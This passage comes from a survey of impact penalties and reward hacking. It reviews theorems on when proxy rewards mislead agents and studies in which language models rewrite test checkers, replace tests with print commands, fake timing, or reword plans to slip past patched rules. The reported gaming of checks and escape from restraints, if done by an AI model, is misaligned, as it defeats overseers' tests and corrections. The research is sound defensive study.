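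The bound can be too large to be useful. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans. If one in a million is harmful and open, designers have 10¹⁴ plans to close. Closing one every second would take about three million years. If each patch closed half of the plans still open, 47 patches would be enough. The breadth of the patches therefore matters much more than whether the number of plans is finite.

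Growing capability breaks the first condition. If the growth eventually stops, the bound still holds, but B must include every harmful plan that ever becomes available to the agent. If the growth continues, the outcome depends on how fast upgrades open harmful plans and how fast designers close them. If each upgrade opens three and designers close two before the next upgrade, the backlog grows by one each time. A broad patch may do better, because it can also close plans that the agent hasn't found yet.

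A patch that creates a new incentive breaks the third condition, and then the cycle can go on forever even with very few plans. The earlier vase example had only four plans, but designers who kept switching between counting and exempting the person's actions would never finish, because each rule makes a different bad plan the best one.

A patch is safe in this respect if it raises the measured impact of harmful plans without changing that of acceptable ones. Changing the baseline usually has other effects too. For instance, the starting-state baseline gave the agent in the Sushi world a reason to interfere.

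### When one reward can stand in for another

Designers could avoid counting plans if they had a penalized score that never rewarded a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent optimizes, with the true reward, which expresses what people want. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

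J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the missing kitchen never outweighs a room that the proxy includes. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, designers can safely leave things out only if those things together matter no more than any one thing they include. That condition is hard to meet for a side-effect penalty that leaves out many small effects.

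The main theorem sets a stricter condition for settings with a finite number of states and actions, and with rewards that depend only on the current state and action, as AUP's score does. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions partly at random, a proxy is unhackable (it never misleads the agent) only when it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or when one of the two rewards values all policies equally and so gives no reason to choose one over another.

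Random policies make this so strict. In the flooded field example, suppose the penalty counts 5 of the 9 units of damage from weakening the dam, and λ is 1.

| Policy | Penalized score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Run the pump | 5 | 5 |
| Weaken the dam | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Toss a coin, then run the pump or do nothing | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The penalized score correctly ranks the pump above the dam and the dam above doing nothing. But it also ranks the dam above the coin toss, which is wrong, so the two rewards are hackable.

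An agent that finds the best policy will still run the pump. Although the rewards are hackable, no harmful plan is open, and patching has ended in the strongest of the four senses. The theorem therefore allows patching to end, but it shows that designers can't assume every increase in the score is an improvement. During training, for example, an agent that has tried only the coin toss might discover the dam before the pump.

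The result still holds if the agent is limited to nearly deterministic policies, or to those that score close to the best on the proxy, but not if it is limited to a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in a finite set behave differently, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. They find this other reward by gradually changing the true reward until it gives equal value to two policies it used to rank differently, stopping before it reverses the order of any pair.

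This result is encouraging, but it doesn't give designers a method, because the construction starts from the true reward, which they don't have. The only difference between the true reward and its partner may also be that the partner treats two policies as equal. The guarantee covers only the policies in the set, so the same two rewards may become hackable if the agent learns a policy outside it.

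Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, which counts a policy as reward hacking only if it was optimized for the proxy and has a lower true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. This is closer to what designers of a side-effect penalty need, because an agent can fall short of the ideal without doing worse than people already do.

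### What happens to the effects an objective leaves out

An earlier section gave the first theorem of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, that optimization drives the attributes missing from an objective to their lowest possible values. This doesn't always harm people, and a second theorem gives the conditions under which it does. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and that at least one missing attribute can fall very low. Optimizing the incomplete objective then eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level.

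The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but the system's objective includes only the first two. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The numbers below show one path the system could take if no amount can fall below 0.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's objective | Total value to people |
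|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective makes people better off for the first half of this path, so designers who tested the system only up to the middle row would have no reason to patch it.

The paper then examines two remedies. One is to hold every missing attribute at its starting value, an idealized form of a side-effect penalty. If the objective values the included attributes as people do, any gain on it is then a real gain. In the example, however, with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the system has no attention left to use, so it gains nothing and stays at its starting total of 16.

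In the other remedy, people update the objective repeatedly. Each time, they include the attributes for which a little more of the limited resource would do the most good, starting with revenue and engagement. They stop the system when all four values reach 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible.

The paper proves that such updates produce steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world only slightly between updates, and doesn't interfere with the updates, and if people know which attributes currently matter most. This is a favourable model of patching, because each correction arrives before the robot has done much damage under the previous objective.

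Combining the remedies also works. People let the robot trade the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one while holding the others fixed. In the example, it could first trade revenue against diversity until both were 5, which raises the total to 18, and then do the same with engagement and well-being to reach 20. The paper proves that this process always converges to the best outcome in its model. Designers still need to know every attribute that people value so they can tell the robot which to trade and which to hold fixed.

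### How many corrections are enough

Suppose designers know which features of the world might matter but not how much each one matters. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a limit on how many corrections the agent can need. The agent faces a series of tasks, each with a known reward. The person it works for also has lasting concerns, such as courtesy to other drivers, which the agent doesn't know. The paper models these concerns as a weighted sum of d listed features, with weights between −1 and 1.

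For each task the agent proposes a plan. If the plan is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and shows the agent the best plan. However awkwardly somebody chooses the tasks, the number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

The agent tracks a region of possible weights and acts on the weights at the region's centre. Each correction rules out everything on one side of the centre, and the agent encloses what is left in a smaller region. With ten features, the volume shrinks by at least 4% each time. The corrections never rule out a small area around the true weights, so the shrinking has to stop.

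| Listed features | Tolerance | Largest possible number of surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 48 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,064 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,571 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 121,027 |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible plans, so a more capable agent can think of many more plans without needing more corrections, as long as the same features describe what people care about. This is the strongest mathematical support for the hope that a good representation could end the patching. But the list of features has to be fairly short, because ten times as many features allow over a hundred times as many surprises.

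Amin and colleagues prove that if someone chooses the hardest possible tasks, any agent's expected number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε). If the agent can choose its own tasks, it can learn all the weights at once by a kind of binary search, and the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on d.

The theorem limits the number of surprises but not when they happen. A surprise may still come after a million tasks without one, so designers may never know that the cycle has ended. The limit also applies only to surprises the person notices. Amin and colleagues argue that a poor plan shouldn't count as a mistake if the person fails to recognize it as poor. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but the most dangerous loopholes are those that people don't notice. And if the agent acts before the person judges the plan, a single mistake could be irreversible.

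### When an unlisted feature appears

Suppose an agent drains one field after another and can run its pump on a quiet route or a noisy one. The noise harms people by 0.2, the tolerance is 0.1, and noise is the only feature on the list. According to the table, the agent can cause at most 14 surprises.

At one field, the quiet route would flood some birds' nests, a loss of 1 for people. The agent doesn't yet know whether people like or dislike noise, and it happens to propose the quiet route. The person corrects it. The nests aren't on the list, so the agent can explain the correction only if people like noise. It now believes that the weight on noise is between 0 and 1, and acts as if it were the midpoint, 0.5.

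The next field has no nests, and the agent proposes the noisy route. The person corrects it again, and the agent lowers its upper limit to 0.5. Further corrections lower the limit to 0.25, then 0.125, but the centre stays above 0. The agent therefore proposes the noisy route at every field without nests, so the surprises never stop.

Designers can at least detect this, because a fifteenth surprise means that one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. If the designers add the nests to the list and start again, the agent can cause at most 48 more surprises. The next unlisted feature could break the new limit in the same way. So the cycle ends if only a limited number of features matter and the designers eventually list them all, but it may not end if new ones keep appearing.

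Automating the patches doesn't remove this condition. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) describe a loop that trains an agent on a proxy reward, asks people whether they prefer its behaviour or that of a safe reference policy, and uses their answers to learn a correction to the proxy. They prove that if the true value of behaviour is a weighted sum of known features, a version of the method has a total shortfall from the best possible behaviour that grows at most roughly in proportion to √T over T rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and the upper limit on it is about a tenth as large after 100 times as many rounds. The total can still keep growing, so the cycle ends only in the sense that the average harm becomes small.

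Another of their theorems doesn't require known features, but it assumes that people's preferences contain no errors and that the corrected reward agrees with all of them. If a new correction then doesn't change the agent's policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference. People have already compared the two, so if they had preferred the reference, the corrected reward would rank it higher and the agent would have changed its policy.

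So if this patch cycle stops, the result is acceptable as long as the reference policy is, but the theorem doesn't show that the cycle will stop. The result can also depend on how hard the agent optimizes. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse.

### Forbidden effects and permitted effects

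A list of forbidden effects allows any effect the designers didn't think to include. If they list the permitted effects instead, anything they overlook is forbidden, so most oversights make the system less useful rather than harmful.

| Situation | List of forbidden effects | List of permitted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed an effect | The agent may cause it | The agent must avoid it or ask |
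| The agent thinks of a new plan | The plan may be a loophole | The list excludes the plan if it changes anything unlisted |
| The agent's model leaves out an effect | The agent may cause it | The agent may cause it |

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that works from a list of permitted effects. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it may not, and those for which permission is unknown. It leaves the unknown ones alone until somebody gives permission.

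In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest path would dirty a carpet. Slower paths require opening a door and moving one of two boxes, and an even slower path goes through the same door but around the boxes. The robot therefore needs to ask about at most four things: the carpet, the door and the two boxes. It never asks about a third box or another door, because the quickest safe path would not involve changing them, whatever the answers to its other questions.

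If the robot can ask only one question, it chooses the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the carpet path would save 10 minutes over a long route the robot already knows is safe, and the path that needs only the door would save 5. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the answer is no and the door would have been fine, a regret of 5 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the answer is no and the carpet would have been fine, a regret of 10 minutes, so it asks about the carpet.

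Such a process has to end, because each answer settles at least one feature and the number of relevant features is finite, but it may end without a plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for a way to ask about as few side effects as possible before the agent either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Doing nothing is a more useful result after such a proof, because people learn that the task can't be done without a side effect they have refused or not yet permitted.

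The guarantee depends on the agent having a complete model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model doesn't cover this effect. The agent can't ask permission for an effect it doesn't know about. This is the unlisted feature problem again, although designers now need a complete list of what can change, which is easier to write than a complete list of what matters.

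Permissions can also be too simple. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who doesn't mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay closed. A yes or no for each door can't express that condition, so a capable agent might combine several permitted changes into a harmful plan.

Their rule also forbids the agent to enter any state in which a locked feature has changed, no matter who changed it. This would stop the agent from persuading an engineer to divert a river. But if a person might walk across the carpet with dirty shoes, the agent may have no permitted plan unless it keeps that person out of the room, which is clinginess again. In a large world, almost every action also changes something the agent has no permission to change, so designers would still have to decide which changes are too small to count.

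### Permitting whatever a person would do

If the agent can learn from human behaviour which effects are permitted, nobody has to list them. The KL penalty described earlier uses this approach when its base model predicts what a trusted person would do. Cohen and colleagues proved that this penalty is unreliable, and their proof also shows that an advanced agent in a new situation can escape its restrictions while incurring only a small penalty.

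Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor, which considers every hypothesis about the person that a computer program could express. It gives each one an initial weight of 2^−length, where length is the number of bits in the program, and updates the weights as it observes the person. The escape works like this:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person acts, and choose some simple event that has never happened.
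2. Construct a second hypothesis, in which the person acts in exactly the same way until the event and pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible afterwards.
3. Both hypotheses have predicted everything so far equally well, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other.
4. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^Δ.
5. When the event happens, the agent starts to pursue its reward without restraint. The KL divergence is at most about Δ bits in total, however long the agent continues.

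If Δ is 30, the predictor gives the change of behaviour a probability of about one in a billion. Even so, the agent incurs a penalty for only about 30 bits and can collect extra reward for the rest of its existence. Δ is small when the reward and the event are both simple to describe.

More data about the person helps surprisingly little. As the data grows, some simple events are no longer unprecedented, but others still are. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

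Real predictors only approximate this ideal, but an experiment with a language model showed the same pattern of a single early increase in KL divergence. The model played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The teacher had a total limit of 20 units of KL divergence and used much of it at the start to switch to saying nothing. Staying silent after that added very little divergence.

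The predictor was meant to list permitted behaviour, but it works more like a list of forbidden behaviour because it leaves some probability for anything the data haven't ruled out. To reverse this, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic predictor, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true description of the person is in the set, the resulting limit is at least as strict as one based on the person's real behaviour. An action the person would never take then gets a probability of zero, so taking it would incur an infinite penalty.

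When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. In an unfamiliar situation, it may only ask for help. An earlier theorem by Cohen and others shows that the chance of asking falls towards zero over time, so under the theorem's assumptions the agent doesn't stay idle forever.

This result comes closest to ending the patch cycle in a way that would last as agents become more capable, because the agent can use a new plan only if every plausible hypothesis about the person gives that plan some probability. It still requires that the person never does the harmful thing and that one of the hypotheses is true. The ideal version would also take far too much computation to run, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical approximation they would trust where a catastrophe was possible.

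## What trained systems do when a loophole is closed

The most direct test of the patch cycle would be to train an agent with an impact measure, find the loophole it learned to use, patch the measure and retrain the agent, repeating this for many rounds. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Researchers have trained agents with an impact measure but without patching it, and they have repeatedly patched written rules and automatic tests while language models looked for ways around them.

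### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

The grid worlds in earlier sections are mostly small enough for an agent to calculate its penalty exactly. SafeLife, by contrast, is a game with billions of possible states. It extends Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive. When SafeLife's developers introduced it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they expected AUP and similar measures to need more research before they would work in large, changing worlds.

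In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and his co-authors tried AUP in this game the following year. The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The reward ignored green cells, so the researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent. The agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

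AUP needs auxiliary goals, and here the researchers used only one, which they didn't choose by hand:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it observed.
2. A neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number, and this number became the reward for the auxiliary goal.
3. Over the next million steps, a second network learned to estimate how well the agent could achieve that goal.
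4. The agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on its task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares the result with an agent trained the same way but without a penalty. The number of steps varied a little between tasks.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, with few green cells around | 28% of the unpenalized agent's | higher |
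| Build grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

An agent with a simpler penalty, based on differences from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. In the third task, where the world keeps changing by itself, it wandered about and usually earned no reward.

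A learned impact measure can prevent a good deal of damage that nobody listed, but it is sensitive to its settings. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. When the researchers replaced the learned auxiliary goal with a random function of the agent's observations, side effects fell only slightly in three of the four tasks.

The experiment provides little evidence about loopholes. The agents trained for millions of steps on a score that included the penalty, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn its gaps, and they still did between 28% and 75% of the usual damage. AUP may have underestimated some of that damage, and λ may have been too small to prevent some of the damage that AUP did register. The researchers compared several penalties, but they didn't search for harmful plans with a low penalty or patch the measure and train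 again. In the main comparison, they also tested the agents on the levels used for training, though AUP still reduced side effects in a separate test where every episode used a new level.

### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers have since applied related penalties to language models. For example, Overman and Bayati's adjustable weight kept the rate of violations in text games near a chosen target. But no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test an impact penalty on a language-model agent through several rounds of patching.

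*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) comes closest to testing a general notion of effects. In its simulated office, each tool is labeled by whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, such as deleting a calendar event or sending an email. A program replays what the agent did and flags any irreversible action that the user hadn't confirmed. This works like a coarse impact measure whose values the designers set by hand.

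In one experiment, training a small model on correct examples raised its success on familiar kinds of task from 53% to 99%. Further training taught some versions to avoid specific bad actions, while a control version received only more correct examples. Learning to avoid bad actions gave no advantage over the control on any test with new tasks or tools.

The model's habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to an online shop with tools it had never used. The model hadn't seen the effect labels during training and had tied the habit to the names of particular tools, a real case of the narrow learning in Armstrong's example of white and blue vases. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. The model had no incentive to seek out the unprotected tools, so the experiment shows how a gap can arise but not whether an optimizer would search for it.

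### SocioHack: a new patch after every exploit

The best evidence on repeated patching comes from SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems that Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They based 32 on real regulations, leaving out the amendments that later closed loopholes. Another 20 are invented, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in fictional worlds. In one of the 32 based on real regulations, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply, and the airline can punish breaches of its terms.

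Each round of training has four steps:

1. A language model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and all the patches so far, and writes six plans.
2. A second model works out which actions each plan involves, what follows from them and how many points they earn.
3. The first model receives a training reward for each plan.
4. The second model turns each successful exploit into a written patch, which joins the rules for the next round.

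The training reward is

- 0 if the plan breaks a patch or has the wrong format
- 0.5 + q if the plan complies but doesn't beat the best score so far
- 1 + q if the plan complies and beats the best score so far

where q is between 0 and 1 and ranks the plan's score within its group. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes. But if an exploit set the current record, the model earns an extra half point by beating that record without using the exploit, so the reward itself favours a search for the next loophole.

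After ten rounds on the real systems, the model had rediscovered the loopholes behind 61.25% of the actual amendments (recall), and 90.85% of its plans matched at least one amendment (precision). Liu and colleagues allowed other methods the same number of plans, 60 per system.

| Method | Adds patches | Trains the model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all 60 plans at once | no | no | 53.75% |
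| Ask again after each patch | yes | no | 42.81% |
| Train after each patch | yes | yes | 61.25% |

Most of the rediscovered loopholes could be found without patches or training. The untrained model found fewer loopholes when it had to work around patches, but training more than made up the difference. Training had no such advantage on the fictional systems, where it found 52.1% of the planted loopholes, compared with 60.6% for writing all the plans at once.

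In the system for drug patents, the model's exploits led to patches in roughly the same order as the real reforms. The first patch matched a 2003 US law, the next matched a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and later ones resembled limits that legislators have proposed but not passed. All of this is public, so the model may have reproduced some of it from its original training.

### Patches that name the wording and leave the mechanism

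Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the real systems.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches in force at the end | Round with the highest score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
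| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The model kept finding loopholes, but no run set a new high score in its second half. Similarly, each loophole in the flooded field earned the agent a little less than the one before, though the damage stayed the same. SocioHack doesn't track damage separately from the score, but Liu and colleagues found that later plans for drug patents and credit cards kept the mechanism of earlier exploits and adapted to the wording of the patches. They explain that many patches restricted the visible way of earning points without changing the underlying mechanism.

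Suppose a patch bans "hidden-city ticketing", in which a traveller books a flight beyond the real destination and gets off at the connection. A later plan might recommend routes through large hubs with hand luggage only, which still lets the traveller get off early. A patch that charged travellers for the journey they actually made would remove the gain regardless of what the trick was called.

Liu and colleagues conclude that patching and exploitation don't settle into a stable state. The growing count of loopholes supports this, but the other columns suggest that the patches had some effect. In the last round, no plan passed in four of the five runs, and about one in six passed in the fifth. Each round contains only six plans, so these rates are rough, but the results suggest that the cycle continues with smaller rewards.

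The researchers also used a model to estimate the smallest number of separate patches needed to close each loophole. On average, the trained model's loopholes needed about as many as those from an evolutionary search, which produces new plans by combining and altering high-scoring ones. The researchers then pooled the plans from all methods and added patches over five rounds, each time targeting the most common remaining loophole. The trained model's plans survived markedly longer. Many of the evolutionary plans looked independent but failed together once a few shared patches were added.

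Liu and colleagues multiplied all the deductions in the scoring criteria, such as 100 points for a suspended social-media account, by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier deductions delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed the recall. One would expect this from the earlier example of the dam, whose measured impact was 0. A plan that never gets the account suspended loses no points, whether the deduction is 100 or 2,000.

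Restraining the training didn't help much either. In three high-stakes systems, average recall was 70% without restraint. Making the model's choices less random brought it down to 57% at best, while a KL penalty (the limit described earlier on how far the model can depart from the base model) left it between 67% and 73%. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to check its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

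### How far SocioHack resembles a side-effect penalty

SocioHack is a simulation in which one AI model scores the plans, writes the patches and judges whether the plans match real amendments. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 93 of 100 sampled matches, and accepted its interpretation of the plans' actions in about 90% of sampled cases. The matching can still make a broad plan look better than it is. One airline plan listed so many tricks that it matched nine of the ten real amendments.

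The quality of the patches is a bigger uncertainty. A loophole may survive because the rules are hard to repair or because the model wrote a poor patch. Experienced regulators might have written broader patches. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) recommends running an exploit against the repaired test instead of trusting a model's verdict that the repair blocks it, but nobody can test a written regulation this way.

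The most important difference is that SocioHack patches rules rather than an impact measure. A rule forbids plans that fit a description, so rewording a plan may be enough to escape it. Rewording doesn't change the plan's consequences, which are what an impact measure scores. SocioHack is therefore good evidence about patches that add another forbidden item to a list, but much weaker evidence about patches that improve a general measure of change.

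### A single penalty with a reliable detector

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had more success with one flat penalty. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can rewrite the checker to accept any answer or change the target to a number it can reach.

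The model they used to test remedies had first learned from about 15,600 worked solutions by a stronger model, of which 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, it cheated in 96% of the final tests. The researchers then changed the reward to

- 1 if the checker passes and the model has solved the puzzle
- 1 − p if the checker passes but the model hasn't solved the puzzle
- 0 if the checker fails

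With penalties p of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, cheating fell below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The share of puzzles that the model really solved recovered and kept improving. Telling the model not to touch the tests also reduced cheating, but it hurt honest performance. The model ended up solving about 40% of the puzzles with the milder wording and none with the stricter wording. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, with the model solving about 78% of the puzzles and almost never cheating.

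It may seem odd that the penalty worked, because a cheat still earned more than an honest failure. A rough calculation explains it. If the model solves a fraction h of the puzzles when it tries honestly, an honest attempt earns h on average and a cheat earns 1 − p. Honest work then pays better when

h > 1 − p

The model has to solve more than 25% of the puzzles at p = 0.75 and more than 75% at p = 0.25. The size of the penalty mattered here because the detector registered every cheat. In SocioHack, the deductions grew much larger but didn't apply to the plans the model had learned to write.

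In Countdown-Code, the checker can pass a wrong answer only if the model has edited something it shouldn't have. A program can catch every such edit by comparing the files before and after, so the penalty covers even edits that nobody has thought of, and the best remaining plan is to solve the puzzle. This penalty is closer to a side-effect penalty than SocioHack's rules are, since it penalizes a change in the world. But the designers knew which change to look for, and the world was small enough to inspect completely, like the tic-tac-toe board in Arbital's argument. Khalifa and colleagues say their test doesn't capture cheating that a model spreads over many steps or conceals.

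### Coming back with a different exploit

A model may return to honest work after an exploit fails and then start cheating again. Wu and Tang (2026) report this pattern in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small language models on programming problems and let them edit the function that tests their code. The models earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing all the tests. Training went through three phases:

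- **Failed cheating, up to about step 10.** The models rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked for specific answers, and the models' own code failed them.
- **Honest work, from about step 10 to step 25.** The models left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, mostly without success.
- **Successful cheating, from about step 25.** The models replaced the tests with commands that only printed a message, so any code passed.

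The pattern appeared in all five repetitions for both models. The first exploit failed because of the models' own mistakes, not because anyone had patched it. But a failed exploit affects a model much as a patched one does, because a plan that looked promising stops earning reward. The honest phase would have misled designers who stopped watching after 20 steps.

Wu and Tang attribute the return to cheating to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. When they used easier problems, one model never went back to cheating, but the other still solved too few problems and did. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner, and the tighter the limit, the sooner they returned. This agrees with the calculation for Countdown-Code and with the earlier point that an agent gains less from a loophole when it has good acceptable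 options.

They then added two penalties. One used a separate AI judge, which they asked only whether an answer seemed to exploit the evaluator. For the other, they recorded how the model's internal activity differs between sentences about taking a shortcut and matching sentences about doing the work properly, and reduced the reward for an answer when the model's activity showed the shortcut pattern. The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini, the stronger of the two models. The last column comes from tests in which the model couldn't edit anything.

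| Training | Rate of cheating | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Penalty on the internal shortcut pattern | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Both penalties are broad, since neither mentions test files, and both helped a great deal. But these detectors are less reliable than comparing files, and the model still cheated in a quarter to a third of cases. Removing its access to the tests worked far better.

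Too many penalties can also leave a model with too little reward for doing the task properly. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model trained on unverified real-world feedback, with penalties for echoing text, repetition, lack of variety and empty answers. Together, the penalties could exceed any reward the model was likely to get. The model began echoing its prompts, then the standing instructions that came with them, and then any familiar text. Reducing the penalties by 60% to 75% restored the balance between penalties and reward. The paper gives no rates for these behaviours, but the sequence resembles the nearest unblocked strategy pattern, because each kind of echo was similar to the one before.

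### Patching with a second attacker

Developers can look for the next loophole before they train or test a system. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe a loop that does this in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. One AI agent tries to pass a test without doing the task, and a second patches the test. A third step checks that legitimate solutions still pass.

They applied the loop to KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics chips. A typical exploit replaces the clock so that any program seems to take no time. They collected attacks and honest solutions from a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran them against successive versions of the test. For the known exploits, they gave the model published descriptions.

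| Version of the test | Known exploits that succeed | The model's own exploits that succeed | Honest solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, after relaxing checks that were too strict | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8, after the same relaxation | 0% | 0% | 98% |

At round 5 the patches seemed to work, but they also rejected every honest solution, much as a side-effect penalty can be so heavy that the agent does nothing. The loop didn't detect the problem because it checked each patch against a single reference solution, which didn't use the standard method of submitting a program. When the researchers relaxed the strictest checks, most of the exploits worked again. Three rounds later, the patches separated exploits from honest solutions.

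The zeros in the last row don't mean that the loopholes had run out, because Zhong and colleagues used the same collection of attacks for every version, so the stronger model couldn't adapt to the patches. The attacker inside the loop, which did adapt, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. One of these exploits made a program look 93,862 times faster by slowing down the competing program.

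That attacker could read the test's source code. In a run without that access, and without patches shared between tasks, it gave up after two rounds, but 52% of the known exploits still worked, and another strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded as often as before any patching. A failed search for loopholes is therefore weak evidence that none are left, unless the searcher is at least as capable as the system the designers want to restrain. The number of attempts also matters. In the training runs that Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected for *SimHack*, cheating became dominant sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem.

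The loop achieved less on Terminal Bench, where the tasks vary more. The success rate of the stronger model's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%.

Whether patching succeeds also depends on how the developers built the test. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) patched ten benchmarks against a working exploit and then searched again. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but the new search found others, and only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching brought that share below 10%, and on two of them to zero. The benchmarks that resisted patching often ran the agent and the grader in the same place, which gave the agent many ways to interfere. Wang and colleagues argue that such flaws need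 a redesign, because no patch to the code can separate the agent from the grader.

Incomplete patching can still improve what a model learns. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on medical tasks using marking schemes written by an AI. Before training, an attacker wrote a useless answer designed to score well, and the system revised the marking scheme up to twice. It then used the scheme even if the attacker could still beat it. Adding this attacker to a system that already improved its tasks and marking schemes raised the smaller model's final score by 2.7 points on a benchmark with marking schemes written by doctors.

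All these loops need some way to tell a real success from an exploit, such as a correct program or an honest answer for comparison. Designers of an impact measure would need an independent measure of damage. SafeLife provides one in its green cells, so researchers could use it to search for plans whose damage AUP underestimates, patch AUP and train the agent again.
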